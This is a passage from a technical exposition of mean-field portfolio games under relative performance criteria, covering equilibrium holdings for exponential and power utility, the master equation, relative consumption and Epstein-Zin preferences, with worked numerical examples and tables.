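The effect of competition is strongest when all managers trade the same stock. The own noise ν is then zero, and everyone has the same μ and σ. Let δ̄ and θ̄ be the population averages of δ and θ. The constants become φ = δ̄μ/σ and ψ = θ̄, and if θ̄ < 1, the equilibrium holding is

π = ( δ + θδ̄/(1 − θ̄) ) μ/σ².

The expression in parentheses is the effective risk tolerance. Each manager invests like a Merton investor who is more tolerant of risk than the manager really is.

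With the base-case values μ = 0.08 and σ = 0.2, μ/σ² is 2, so a manager with δ = 1 who does not compete with others holds $2 million. If everyone has δ = 1 and θ = 0.5, the effective risk tolerance is 2 and each manager holds $4 million. The same manager would hold $6 million if the others' risk tolerance averaged 2, and $7 million if their risk tolerance averaged 1 but their competition weights averaged 0.8.

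Now let half of the managers have θ = 0 and the other half θ = 0.8, all with δ = 1, so the average weight is 0.4. Managers with θ = 0 hold 2, as they would alone. Those with θ = 0.8 have an effective risk tolerance of 1 + 0.8/0.6 = 2.333 and hold 4.667. The average holding is 3.333, so the best response for a manager with θ = 0.8 is 2 + 0.8 × 3.333 = 4.667, which matches.

A shared stock hedges the benchmark perfectly. Each manager owns θ times the average holding in addition to the Merton portfolio, and the gains and losses on this extra stock cancel the benchmark's movements. The score therefore behaves as if the manager held only the Merton portfolio and there were no benchmark. If the stock loses 20 per cent in a year, every fund in the population with θ = 0.5 loses $800,000 on its holding of $4 million. The managers subtract half of the average loss, so their scores fall by $400,000,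 the same amount they would lose on a holding of $2 million with no competition.

The value of the game confirms this. With ν = 0 and one stock, the profit on the hedge equals θD and the last charge is zero, so ρ = μ²/(2σ²) for any competition weights. In the example, that is worth $80,000 a year to each manager. The simplified formula that Lacker and Zariphopoulou print for this case gives too high a value because the final term of ρ was lost in the substitution. For θ = 0.5, it would give $160,000. The error does not affect the equilibrium holdings or the theorem.

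Bäuerle and Göll, who also assume a shared market, reach the same result with a no-arbitrage argument. The manager first buys a portfolio that matches θ times the others' wealth, then invests what is left as if alone. Under exponential utility, the amount left over doesn't affect the holding and may be negative.

### Competition weights close to 1

If everyone has the same δ and θ, the holding in a shared stock is the Merton portfolio divided by 1 − θ. It doubles at θ = 0.5, is ten times as large at θ = 0.9, and grows without limit as θ approaches 1. Own noise keeps the holding bounded. The next table shows the equilibrium holding in millions of dollars for identical managers with δ = 1, μ = 0.08 and σ = 0.2.

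| θ | ν = 0.2 (base case) | ν = 0.05 | ν = 0 (shared stock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.56 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 12.3 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 27.6 | 200 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 32.0 | none |

At θ = 0.99, managers in a shared stock each hold $200 million, but their scores carry the risk of only $2 million because the other $198 million offsets the benchmark. If the stock fell 20 per cent, each fund would lose $40 million and each manager's score would fall by $400,000. Clients who pay for relative performance to filter out shared luck would get funds whose returns depend almost entirely on that luck.

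Such positions are possible because the model has no borrowing limits and exponential utility allows wealth to become arbitrarily negative. Lenders and regulators would stop real funds long before this point, so the figures in the lower right of the table are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

At θ = 1, the shared-stock game has no constant equilibrium, because each manager wants to hold the average amount plus a Merton portfolio of $2 million, and not everyone can be above the average. If all expect an average of $200 million, they hold $202 million, and if they expect $202 million, they hold $204 million. The euro game with θ = 2 failed in the same way, because the actual average was always 5 above the guess.

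The assumption μ > 0 matters because, if μ were 0, the stock would offer no reward for risk, φ would be zero, and the equation would reduce to C = C. Any common holding would then be an equilibrium, since managers who care only about the comparison would be content to copy one another.

Because θ can't exceed 1, ψ = 1 only if practically every manager has θ = 1 and an asset with no noise of its own. A few managers who ignore the others are enough to restore an equilibrium in the shared stock. If 10 per cent have θ = 0 and the rest have θ = 1, then θ̄ = 0.9, the first group holds 2, the second holds 22 and the average is 20. With only 1 per cent in the first group, the second holds 202. The smaller the first group, the more the second must hold to satisfy the consistency condition.

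The theorem does not cover weights above 1, where its formula gives results as strange as those of the euro game. If all managers trade the shared stock with θ = 1.5, the formula gives a holding of −4, so they would all short a stock with a positive expected return. Each would do this as a hedge, because they expect the others to short the stock and would fall behind them if its price dropped.

### No common noise, no effect

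At the opposite extreme, suppose that σ = 0 for every asset. Then φ and ψ are both zero, and everyone holds the Merton portfolio δμ/ν², even at θ = 1. The average fund's final wealth is E[ξ] + E[μα]T, which is known from the start, and subtracting a known amount doesn't change the best portfolio for a manager with exponential utility. The portfolios therefore don't reveal how much the managers care about beating the average.

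In the exponential model, θ therefore affects portfolios only through shared risk. Holdings data could at best identify the product of a manager's competition weight and the average fund's exposure. So a study that found no sign of competition among managers of unrelated assets would provide little evidence about how much they care about their rank or their lead.

### How far uniqueness reaches

The equilibrium strategies in the theorem are constant, but no manager can do better with any other admissible strategy, even one that reacts to prices or wealth.

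The uniqueness half is narrower and covers only constant equilibria, in which each type fixes its holding at time zero. It doesn't exclude equilibria in which holdings change with time, with the managers' own wealth or with the path of B, because the proof assumes that the others' holdings are constant. That assumption makes the average a Brownian motion with a constant drift and reduces the problem to an HJB equation in one state. If the others bought more after each rise in B, the average fund's exposure would be random, and the equation would no longer apply.

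If ψ < 1, allowing holdings to vary over time on a schedule fixed in advance adds no equilibria. When the others follow such a schedule α(t), the average fund's exposure is a known function C(t), and the same calculation works with D and C depending on time. The best response at time t is the Merton portfolio plus θσC(t)/(σ² + ν²), so consistency requires C(t) = φ + ψC(t) at every moment, and the only solution is the same constant as before. Lacker and Zariphopoulou make a similar remark about the finite game, noting that the time-dependent HJB equation would need some care. They leave open whether that game has equilibria in which holdings depend on wealth. For the mean-field game, Fu and Zhou (2021) later extended uniqueness to all bounded strategies in *Mean Field Portfolio Games*. Their proof is for power utility, and they say it carries over to the exponential case.

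## Power utility and the geometric average

Power utility, unlike exponential utility, accepts only positive scores. The additive score X − θX̄ can fall below zero, while the multiplicative score X · X̄^(−θ) is positive whenever wealth is. With the geometric average as X̄, the logarithm of the multiplicative score is

log X(T) − θ E[log X(T) | B],

which has the same form as the additive score, with log wealth in place of wealth. The method of the exponential game therefore carries over almost unchanged.

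From here on, the control π is the share of the fund's wealth in the risky asset, so that

dX = πX (μ dt + ν dW + σ dB).

### One manager's best response

Suppose that the other managers follow a strategy α that gives each type a constant share. Itô's formula for their log wealth, averaged over types and own noise with the path of B fixed, gives

d log X̄ = m dt + C dB, with m = E[μα − ½(σ² + ν²)α²] and C = E[σα].

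As in the exponential game, C is the average fund's exposure to the common noise, now as a proportion of its wealth. In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, Lacker and Zariphopoulou keep X̄ as a second state variable next to the manager's wealth. The score R = X · X̄^(−θ) alone is enough, though, because it follows

dR/R = [ π(μ − θσC) − θm + ½θ²C² ] dt + νπ dW + (σπ − θC) dB.

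The noise terms match those of the exponential game, but the drift contains a new term, −θσCπ, because the score is a ratio. Let θ = 1 and suppose that the average fund gains or loses 10 per cent with equal probability, while one fund moves 20 per cent in the same direction. That fund's lead in dollars averages zero, but its ratio to the average becomes 1.2/1.1 = 1.091 or 0.8/0.9 = 0.889, which averages 0.990. The ratio averages less than 1 because the fund's lead is divided by 1.1 when it is positive and by 0.9 when it is negative.

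The HJB equation for the best expected utility v(t, r) is

vₜ + max over π of { [π(μ − θσC) − θm + ½θ²C²] r vᵣ + ½ [ν²π² + (σπ − θC)²] r² vᵣᵣ } = 0,

with v(T, r) = U(r). For δ ≠ 1, try v(t, r) = f(t) U(r). Every term then contains the factor r^(1−1/δ), which cancels and leaves an equation for f alone. In this sense the HJB equation separates. The manager's problem reduces to choosing the π that maximises

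π(μ − θσC) − [ν²π² + (σπ − θC)²]/(2δ).

The best response is

π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) − θ(δ − 1)σC/(σ² + ν²).

For δ = 1, v(t, r) = log r + f(t) solves the equation, and the same formula holds.

### Why the effect changes sign at δ = 1

The second term of the best response combines two effects:

- a hedge of θσC/(σ² + ν²), as in the exponential game;
- a reduction of δθσC/(σ² + ν²), because moving with the average slows the growth of the ratio.

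As before, the size of the hedge doesn't depend on δ. The reduction grows with δ, because it is a response to lower expected growth and managers with a higher δ respond to growth more strongly. Competition therefore raises the holding when δ < 1, where the hedge is larger than the reduction, and lowers it when δ > 1. In the base case with θ = 0.5, suppose that all other managers hold a share of 1. The best response is then 0.625 for a manager with δ = 0.5, compared with 0.5 alone, and 1.75 for a manager with δ = 2, compared with 2 alone.

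At δ = 1 the two effects cancel. A manager with log utility maximises the expected value of log X − θ log X̄ and can't influence the second term, so the manager's best strategy doesn't depend on what the others do.

The effect of the population average on the value of an extra dollar also reverses at δ = 1. That value is proportional to X^(−1/δ) · X̄^(−θ(1−1/δ)). With θ = 0.5 and the manager's own wealth unchanged, an extra dollar at δ = 0.5 is worth 1.1 if the average fund ends at 1.21 and 0.9 if it ends at 0.81. At δ = 2, it is worth 0.95 and 1.05 in the same two cases, so the manager now values money more when the others are poor. Under exponential utility, a higher average always makes an extra dollar more valuable, and competition never reduces the holding.

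### A constant equilibrium for all parameters

In equilibrium, α is every type's best response. Multiplying the best response by σ and averaging over types gives C = φ − ψC, where

φ = E[δμσ/(σ² + ν²)] and ψ = E[θ(δ − 1)σ²/(σ² + ν²)].

So C = φ/(1 + ψ), and the equilibrium holding is

π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) − θ(δ − 1)σ/(σ² + ν²) · φ/(1 + ψ).

The division is always possible. Since δ > 0, the factor δ − 1 is greater than −1. The other two factors in ψ, the competition weight θ and the common share of the variance, lie between 0 and 1. The product of all three is then above −1 for every type, and so is its average, ψ. Lacker and Zariphopoulou conclude that whenever φ and ψ are finite, there is exactly one constant equilibrium. In the exponential game, the corresponding equation has no solution when ψ = 1.

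On a graph of actual against expected exposure, the line now has slope −ψ, which is always below 1. It slopes downward when bold managers have enough weight to make ψ positive. If ψ exceeds 1, repeated guessing moves away from the equilibrium, as in the euro game with θ = −3, but the line still meets the diagonal exactly once.

When all managers are of the same type, the holding simplifies to

π = δμ / ((1 + θ(δ − 1))σ² + ν²).

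### One shared stock

If all managers also trade the same stock, ν = 0 and the holding is δ/(1 + θ(δ − 1)) times μ/σ². That factor is the effective risk tolerance. Its inverse, the effective risk aversion, equals (1 − θ)/δ + θ, a weighted average of the manager's own risk aversion 1/δ and the log investor's risk aversion of 1.

The next table uses μ/σ² = 2. The power-utility columns show shares of wealth, and the last column repeats the exponential holdings in millions of dollars.

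| θ | Power, δ = 0.5 | Power, δ = 1 | Power, δ = 2 | Exponential, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 2 | 2.667 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.818 | 2 | 2.105 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |

Competition pulls both cautious and bold managers towards the log investor's share, and at θ = 1 everyone holds it. To see why an equilibrium survives there, suppose that the others hold the share q and one manager holds π. The ratio X/X̄ then has the expected growth rate

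(π − q)(μ − σ²q).

With μ = 0.08 and σ = 0.2, an extra unit of π adds 4 percentage points a year to this rate if the others hold 1, adds nothing if they hold 2, and subtracts 4 points if they hold 3. When everyone holds 2, a manager who deviates takes on risk for no gain, so no manager wants to deviate, whatever their δ.

In the exponential game with θ = 1, the expected lead X − X̄ grows at the rate (π − q)μ, where π is the manager's dollar holding of the stock and q is the average holding. With μ = 8%, an extra million dollars in the stock adds $80,000 a year to the expected lead however much the others hold, so every manager wants to hold more than the average. Unlike subtracting the average, dividing by it makes the stock less attractive as the others buy more.

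### When cautious managers hold more stock than bold ones

In a mixed population that shares one stock, let q be the average share. The best response is

π = θq + δ(μ/σ² − θq).

In the first part, the manager copies the average portfolio, scaled by θ. The second part is a position in the stock proportional to the manager's risk tolerance, and it is negative if θq exceeds μ/σ².

In a population with an average δ of 2 and an average θ of 0.2, uncorrelated, and again with μ/σ² = 2, the equilibrium average is q = 3.333. A manager with θ = 0.9 then holds 3 − δ, which is 2.5 for δ = 0.5 and −1 for δ = 4. The manager with δ = 4 would hold 8 if investing alone, but here shorts the stock. Lacker and Zariphopoulou explain that such a manager can't comfortably take as large a long position as the others, and so does better by betting on a fall in the stock, when the others lose most. Lacker and Soret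 call the competition weight at which the bet changes sign the critical weight, which is 0.6 here.

The reversal requires some managers with δ > 1, because otherwise the critical weight is at least 1. Dianetti, Riedel and Stanca (2024), in *Optimal Consumption and Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria with Epstein-Zin Utility*, describe a relative risk aversion of 2 as a typical empirical value, which corresponds to δ = 0.5. If all managers have δ = 0.5, competition raises their holdings, as it does under exponential utility, but never above the log investor's share.

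The average also depends on which managers are competitive. Suppose half are cautious, with δ = 0.5, and half are bold, with δ = 2, and that one group has θ = 1 and the other has θ = 0. If the cautious group competes, its members hold 2.667, the others hold 4 and the average is 3.333. If the bold group competes, its members hold 2.333, the others hold 1 and the average is 1.667. In the exponential game, swapping the weights this way would leave the average unchanged.

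### Relative consumption

Lacker and Soret let each manager also withdraw and spend a fraction c of the fund per year, so the wealth equation gains the term −cX dt. The manager maximises

E[ ∫ U(cX · (average of cX)^(−θ)) dt + ε U(X(T) · X̄^(−θ)) ],

where both averages are geometric and ε is the weight on final wealth. The equilibrium holdings are exactly those of the game without consumption. If the others spend at rates fixed in advance, their spending slows the growth of the average but doesn't change its exposure to B, and the best holding depends only on that exposure.

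Other things equal, the manager's best c at any moment is proportional to the average consumption rate raised to the power −θ(δ − 1). When the others spend more, a manager with δ < 1 also spends more, one with δ > 1 spends less, and a log investor doesn't react. Averaging these responses involves dividing by 1 + E[θ(δ − 1)], which is always positive, so relative consumption never prevents an equilibrium.

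In equilibrium, the consumption rate solves

c′ = c(c − β), with c(T) = λ.

The constant λ depends on the weights on final wealth and equals 1 if ε = 1 for everyone. The constant β depends on the market and on the managers' preferences. If the managers all trade the same stock, β equals μ²/(2σ²) · δₑ(1 − δₑ), where δₑ is the effective risk tolerance. The rate rises over time if λ > β and falls if λ < β.

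For a log investor β = 0, and the spending rate is 1/(T − t + ε). With ε = 1 and ten years to go, that is 9.1 per cent of wealth a year. Managers with δ = 2 who invest in the shared stock start at 3.4 per cent if they ignore each other, because they are willing to wait for their large positions to pay off. With θ = 0.5 they start at 7.4 per cent, and with θ = 1 they spend at the same rate as log investors. For δ = 0.5 the starting rate falls only from 10.1 per cent without competition to 9.1 per cent with θ = 1.

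Lacker and Soret emphasise that consumption depends on δ and θ in a complicated way, and that managers in an intermediate range of risk tolerance cut their spending rate over time. For ε = 1, this range exists only if μ/σ exceeds √8, or about 2.83. Their illustrations use μ/σ = 5, while the shared stock here has a ratio of 0.4, so managers in a realistic market are unlikely to cut their spending rate over time unless final wealth has a large weight.

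Their uniqueness proof covers equilibria with constant holdings and a consumption rate that varies continuously with time. Fu (2022), in *Mean Field Portfolio Games with Consumption*, shows that the same equilibrium is the only one among all bounded strategies. The proof matches each equilibrium with a solution of a BSDE, then shows that the BSDE has only one solution. It also covers growth rates and volatilities that vary over time in a way known in advance. In that case, the earlier formula gives the holding at each moment from the values at that moment.

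Fu also considers exponential utility with additive comparisons. Each manager wants to spend an individual amount plus θ times the average spending. The solution has 1 − E[θ] in a denominator, so it breaks down when everyone has θ = 1, even if the managers' assets share no risk.

Without common noise, the average affects only spending. The power-utility model in *A Mean Field Game Approach to Relative Investment-Consumption Games with Habit Formation* (2024) has no common noise, so managers know the benchmarks for consumption and final wealth in advance. Dividing by these benchmarks leaves managers holding the Merton portfolio but changes when they prefer to spend.

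### Separating attitudes to risk and to time

In power utility, δ measures both how willing managers are to take risks and how willing they are to postpone consumption for a higher return. Economists call the second trait the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. A manager with δ = 0.5 must therefore have an elasticity of 0.5, although Dianetti and colleagues note that asset-pricing models commonly use an elasticity above 1.

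Epstein-Zin preferences give the elasticity its own parameter, κ. Let y be the manager's consumption divided by the average consumption to the power θ. Utility V(t) is the expected value, given what the manager knows at time t, of a final term plus the integral over the remaining time of

η G^(1−1/δ) · [(y/G)^(1−1/κ) − 1] / (1 − 1/κ).

Here η is the manager's discount rate, and G is the score whose power utility equals V, so V = G^(1−1/δ)/(1 − 1/δ). Current utility thus depends on how consumption compares with the value of the manager's own prospects. If κ = δ, the expression reduces to ηU(y) − ηV, which is ordinary discounted power utility.

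Dianetti and colleagues find an explicit equilibrium for this game. They assume that neither δ nor κ is 1, and that κ is either at least as large as both 1 and δ or no larger than either. The equilibrium holding is the same as before and doesn't depend on κ. The consumption rate again solves c′ = c(c − β) with c(T) = λ, but both constants now depend on κ. For managers of the same type,

β = (ηκ − (κ − 1)ι)/(1 + θ(κ − 1)) and λ = ε^(−κ/(1+θ(κ−1))),

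where ι is the certain growth rate of the score that the managers value as much as their risky one. If prospects improve, managers with κ < 1 spend more now, and those with κ > 1 save more.

This can reverse the path of spending. One example is a thirty-year game with the shared stock, δ = θ = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a weight of ε = 40 on final wealth. With κ = 0.5, as power utility requires, managers start by spending 4.6 per cent of their wealth a year and end at 8.5 per cent. With κ = 1.5, they start at 1.7 per cent and end at 1.2 per cent. Both groups hold a share of 1.333 in the stock throughout, so portfolio data alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish them.

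Dianetti and colleagues prove uniqueness only among equilibria with constant holdings and consumption rates fixed in advance. Fu and Horst (2025), in *Mean Field Portfolio Games with Epstein-Zin Preferences*, prove that no other bounded equilibrium exists. General uniqueness theorems didn't help, because even with ordinary power utility the game satisfies neither the Lasry-Lions condition nor displacement monotonicity. Methods based on order don't apply in general either, because managers with δ > 1 hold less when the others hold more. Fu and Horst also couldn't use the dynamic programming argument that Fu had used for power utility, so they applied a stochastic maximum principle to log wealth and showed that every equilibrium must come from a solution of one BSDE.

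### Power utility with an arithmetic average

The additive score X − θX̄ works with power utility if all managers trade in the same market. The game then has exactly one equilibrium if every manager has money left after reproducing the benchmark and each one-agent problem has a unique solution, by the no-arbitrage argument of Bäuerle and Göll.

For power utility in one stock with constant μ and σ, a manager's dollar holding is the Merton share of X − θX̄ plus θ times the average dollar holding. If all managers have the same δ, the average holding is the Merton share of X̄. The two parts add up to the Merton share of X whatever the competition weights, so competition doesn't change anyone's portfolio. With δ = 2 and θ = 0.5, everyone holds 4 times their wealth in the stock, compared with 2.667 times under the geometric comparison.

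When risk tolerances differ, competition narrows the gap between portfolios. Suppose half the managers have δ = 0.5 and half have δ = 2, all with θ = 0.5 and $10 million each. Without competition, they would hold $10 million and $40 million of the stock, respectively. In the game they start with $17.5 million and $32.5 million. The equilibrium is explicit, but the share of each fund held in the stock changes over time because the funds grow at different speeds.

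This solution fails when managers also face their own individual noise. The score must stay positive on every path, and no manager can guarantee that when the average moves with the market. A manager who holds stock may lose almost everything through individual noise while the average stays high, and one who holds none may fall behind when the market rises. Lacker and Zariphopoulou warned that the additive criterion could therefore lead to trivial or meaningless solutions.

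They also considered dividing by the arithmetic average. This keeps the score positive, but the average follows no simple equation. In the mean-field limit, this is a problem only for mixed populations. If all managers are of the same type and hold the same constant share, their individual noise averages out, and the arithmetic average differs from the geometric one only by a factor known in advance, so the equilibrium holding is the same for both.

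In a mixed population, the funds with the largest holdings dominate the arithmetic average after a market rise, so the average's exposure to B changes over time. The best response then changes too, and constant shares are no longer an equilibrium unless everyone has log utility. With log utility, all managers hold the Merton portfolio under either average.

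## General utilities and nonlinear dependence on the average

The two games solved so far each pair a utility function with a way of comparing: exponential utility with a difference, power utility with a ratio. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou drop the pairing and simplify the market instead. All managers trade one stock with growth rate μ and volatility σ, so there is no own noise. They may start with different wealth, but they share a utility function G and a payoff of

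G( X(T) − F(X̄(T)) ).

The coupling function F turns the arithmetic average of wealth, X̄, into the benchmark that each manager subtracts. Setting F(X̄) = θX̄ recovers the additive score. A nonlinear F can describe a bonus contract that deducts part of the peers' average gain but ignores their average loss.

### The master equation

Unlike the method used so far, the master equation does not require an initial guess about the average, because its unknown is a function defined for every distribution of wealth in the population. Let V(x, m, t) be the best expected payoff of a manager with wealth x at time t, when the population's wealth distribution is m and everyone follows the equilibrium from then on.

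An equation for V includes a derivative with respect to the population. If one of n managers has wealth z and gains a small amount h, V changes by about V_m(x, z) h/n, where V_m is the Lions derivative. If V depends on the population only through its mean x̄, V_m is the ordinary derivative of V with respect to x̄ for every z.

Over a short time dt, a manager with wealth z gains π(z)(μ dt + σ dB), where π(z) is the equilibrium holding at that wealth. Applying Itô's formula to V gives

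Vₜ + μ π(x) Vₓ + ½ σ² π(x)² Vₓₓ
+ μ ∫ π(z) V_m(x, z) dm(z) + σ² π(x) ∫ π(z) Vₓ_m(x, z) dm(z)
+ ½ σ² ∫∫ π(z) π(y) V_mm(x, z, y) dm(z) dm(y) + ½ σ² ∫ π(z)² ∂V_m/∂z dm(z) = 0,

with V(x, m, T) = G(x − F(x̄)). The first line is the usual HJB equation for one manager. The second contains the average growth of the other funds and the tendency of all funds to move together. The third contains the second-order effects of the others' movements. (The 2024 paper omits the very last term, which is zero when V depends only on the mean.)

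The products of different funds' movements remain in the limit because common noise, unlike own noise, doesn't average out.

### Why a second equation is needed

In the euro game, the best control was −uₓ, which depends only on the manager's own payoff function. In such games, substituting the control into the master equation leaves one equation with one unknown.

The investment game doesn't allow this. The terms that contain the manager's own holding are

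π [ μ Vₓ + σ² ∫ π(z) Vₓ_m(x, z) dm(z) ] + ½ σ² π² Vₓₓ,

and setting their derivative to zero gives the compatibility condition:

π(x) Vₓₓ + ∫ π(z) Vₓ_m(x, z) dm(z) = −(μ/σ²) Vₓ.

The best holding at wealth x depends on the holdings at every other wealth z, because those holdings determine how the benchmark will move with B. The condition is therefore an equation for the whole function π and must hold simultaneously with the master equation. For exponential utility and F(x̄) = θx̄, it reduces to π = δμ/σ² + θ × (average holding), which is the earlier best response for a shared stock.

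Souganidis and Zariphopoulou derive the two equations by writing the HJB equations of n managers and letting n grow. They call the derivation formal, meaning that they assume without proof that the best payoffs are smooth and converge.

### The benchmark as something to buy

The solution rests on the fact that the managers share a single stock and a single source of noise. By trading the stock, a manager can reproduce any final amount that depends only on the path of B. Let f(x̄, t) be the cost at time t of a portfolio that ends up worth exactly F(X̄(T)). As in the no-arbitrage argument of Bäuerle and Göll, a manager with wealth x can set aside f and invest the remaining x − f as if alone. This suggests

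V(x, m, t) = v(x − f(x̄, t), t),

where v is the best expected payoff without competition, which solves

vₜ − ½ (μ/σ)² vₓ²/vₓₓ = 0, with v(x, T) = G(x).

Let r = −vₓ/vₓₓ be the risk tolerance that goes with v, so that a manager without competitors holds (μ/σ²) r(x, t). Write f′ and f″ for the derivatives of f in x̄, and q for the average holding. The compatibility condition then becomes

π(x) = (μ/σ²) r(x − f, t) + f′ q.

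After substituting this, the master equation splits into the equation for v and a remainder,

fₜ + ½ σ² q² f″ = 0, with f(x̄, T) = F(x̄).

This is the type of equation that prices an option, with the average fund in place of the stock. It carries the benchmark backward from F at the final time to its cost at earlier times. But the volatility of the average fund, σq, is not given in advance. Averaging the formula for π(x) over the population gives

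q = (μ/σ²) A/(1 − f′),

where A is the average of r(y − f, t) over the wealth y of all managers. The equation for f and the equilibrium holding are then

fₜ + ½ (μ/σ)² A²/(1 − f′)² · f″ = 0,

π(x) = (μ/σ²) [ r(x − f, t) + f′/(1 − f′) · A ].

The factor f′/(1 − f′) is the sum of successive rounds of hedging. If the average fund gains a dollar, the cost of covering the benchmark rises by f′ dollars, so each manager holds extra stock worth f′ times the average holding. These purchases raise the average holding, so managers need a further hedge f′ times as large as the first, and each later round is again f′ times the one before. The sum f′ + f′² + f′³ + … equals f′/(1 − f′) when f′ lies between 0 and 1. The slope f′ has the same role as θ in the case of a shared stock, and the hedge again grows without limit as f′ approaches 1.

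Souganidis and Zariphopoulou therefore assume that 1 − F′ stays between two positive constants, which keeps 1 − f′ between the same constants at all earlier times. The assumption allows F to slope downward, so it covers homophilous managers.

If F is steeper than 1 in places, the equilibrium may not be unique. One example is F(m) = 4 tanh(m), the target in the euro game with three equilibria. A manager's final score is the wealth produced by the part of the fund invested as if there were no other managers. If these scores average zero on some path of B, then X̄(T) = 4 tanh(X̄(T)), so the average fund may end at 0 or at about ±3.997. There is one equilibrium in which all managers expect the highest solution on every path, and another in which they all expect the lowest. Common noise left the euro game with a single equilibrium, but not this one, because the managers choose their own exposure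 to the noise.

### What G and F must satisfy

G must be increasing, concave and four times differentiable, with a slope that grows without bound for large losses and falls to zero for large gains. Its risk tolerance, −G′/G″, must stay above some positive number and have a bounded slope. Exponential utility meets these conditions, but power utility doesn't because its risk tolerance falls to zero as wealth does.

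The paper states the solution for every such G combined with every F that meets the slope condition, but its derivation is complete only if G is exponential or F is linear. Otherwise A depends on how wealth is spread across managers as well as on its mean. For example, if risk tolerance is a convex function of wealth, a population with very rich and very poor managers takes more risk than one with equal wealth and the same average. Its average fund is then more volatile, which changes the effect of a curved benchmark. So f must depend on the whole distribution, but the derivation differentiates it only through the average. *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information*, by the same authors, replaces f(x̄, t) with a function of the whole distribution and notes that nobody knows whether the resulting equation always has a smooth solution.

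An equilibrium exists even without that answer. Suppose that all managers set aside the same amount p at the start and invest the rest as if alone. The average final wealth then has to satisfy

X̄(T) − F(X̄(T)) = average final wealth from the money invested as if alone.

Because the slope of F stays below 1, this equation determines X̄(T) on every path of B. A larger p lowers the right-hand side on every path, which lowers X̄(T) and the cost of a portfolio that reproduces it. That cost must equal the managers' current average wealth, and only one p achieves this. For a general G and F, we therefore lack only a smooth f, which the master equation needs.

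### Any utility with a linear benchmark

If F(x̄) = θx̄ with θ between 0 and 1, then f(x̄, t) = θx̄ at all times, because a linear function has f″ = 0. The equilibrium follows for any admissible G. Let Y_y(t) be the wealth at time t of a manager who starts with y, has nobody to beat and invests optimally. If x̄ is the average starting wealth, a manager who starts with x has

X(t) = Y_{x−θx̄}(t) + θ/(1−θ) × (population average of Y_{y−θx̄}(t)),

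where y runs over the starting wealth of all managers. The holding is the same combination of the holdings behind these wealth paths. At time zero the second term is θ/(1−θ) × (1−θ)x̄ = θx̄, so the two parts add up to x. Under exponential utility, r = δ, and the holding is δμ/((1−θ)σ²), as in the earlier model with one shared stock.

Starting wealth does not affect holdings under exponential utility, but it does under other utilities. One example is a utility function whose risk tolerance at wealth x is √(x² + 1), with both in millions of dollars. It belongs to the SAHARA family, in which risk tolerance is lowest at zero wealth and rises in both directions, so managers become more willing to take risk as their losses deepen. For this utility, r(x, t) = √(x² + exp((μ/σ)²(T − t))).

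Let μ = 0.08, σ = 0.2 and θ = 0.5, and suppose the game lasts a year. Half of the managers start with $2 million and half with $10 million. The average is $6 million and everyone sets aside $3 million, which leaves the first group with −$1 million and the second with $7 million.

| Starting wealth | Holding without competition | Own part in the game | Hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.55 | 2.95 | 8.56 | 11.51 |
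| 10 | 20.12 | 14.17 | 8.56 | 22.72 |

Both groups buy the same hedge because they face the same benchmark. Compared with what they would hold alone, the hedge more than doubles the poorer managers' holding but raises the richer managers' by only 13 per cent. In a good year with B(1) = 1, the money invested as if alone ends at −0.27 for the poorer group and 11.36 for the richer, with an average of 5.54. Since θ/(1−θ) = 1, the hedge adds this average to each group's result, and they finish with 5.28 and 16.90. Subtracting half the new average of 11.09 gives back −0.27 and 11.36.

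The decomposition also holds in the mean-field version of the game studied by Bäuerle and Göll, where managers may differ in utility and competition weight as well as wealth. The factor becomes θ/(1 − θ̄), where θ is the manager's own weight and θ̄ is the population's average weight, which must be below 1. Their uniqueness result also covers strategies that react to prices.

The argument doesn't need a concave utility function either. In the game with n managers, it also applies to cumulative prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when ahead of a reference point and seek it when behind. The reference point is θ times the others' average wealth. With an added limit on how far a manager may fall behind it, the equilibrium is again a combination of one-agent solutions.

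### A benchmark that counts only gains

Now let the benchmark be curved. Every manager has exponential utility with δ = 1 and starts with $10 million. The bonus contract deducts half of any amount by which the average fund finishes above 10, so

F(m) = ½ max(m − 10, 0).

(The theorem requires a smooth F, but rounding off the corner at 10 barely changes the numbers.) Exponential utility makes A = 1, so the equation for f no longer involves the spread of wealth. A change of variables then turns it into the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. Let z = x̄ − f(x̄, t) be the average amount that managers invest as if alone, and let g(z, t) be the average wealth x̄ that leaves z. Then

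g_t + ½ (μ/σ)² g_zz = 0,

where g(z, T) equals z up to 10 and 10 + 2(z − 10) above it. Solving this with the same μ and σ gives a holding of

π = 2 (1 + Φ(d)), with d = (z − 10)/(0.4 √(T − t)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Φ(d) is the probability that the average fund will finish above 10, calculated as in option pricing, with the stock's expected gain removed.

Each manager always holds between $2 million of the stock, the amount without competition, and $4 million, the amount if the contract always deducted half of the average. With a year to go, each holds $2.78 million. If the average fund has risen to $10.5 million by midyear, each holds $3.59 million, and if it has fallen to $9.5 million, each holds $2.07 million. The managers buy after the market rises and sell after it falls, although the stock's prospects have not changed and a manager with exponential utility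 would never trade this way without competition. This contract has no constant equilibrium.

In a good year with B(1) = 1, the average fund finishes at 10.90, compared with 10.56 without competition. In a bad year with B(1) = −1, it finishes at 9.65 instead of 9.76. The value of f is 0.11 at the start, so the contract is as bad for each manager as losing $110,000 of starting wealth.

The model does not determine which F real managers have. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou point out that earlier models used linear and power forms because they were easy to solve, and that there is still no theory of which forms are suitable.

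### Learning the stock's growth rate

Investors can estimate a stock's volatility fairly well from past prices, but not its growth rate. In the 2026 paper, the growth rate is fixed but unknown. All managers start with the same beliefs about it, including that it lies between two positive bounds, and update those beliefs from the same prices.

Suppose they consider rates of 4 and 12 per cent a year equally likely, with σ = 0.2, so their estimate is 8 per cent. If the stock's daily returns then add up to 28 per cent over a year, the probability of the higher rate rises to 0.60 and the estimate to 8.8 per cent. If they add up to −12 per cent, the estimate falls to 7.2 per cent. A yearly return one standard deviation from the estimate therefore changes it by only 0.8 percentage points.

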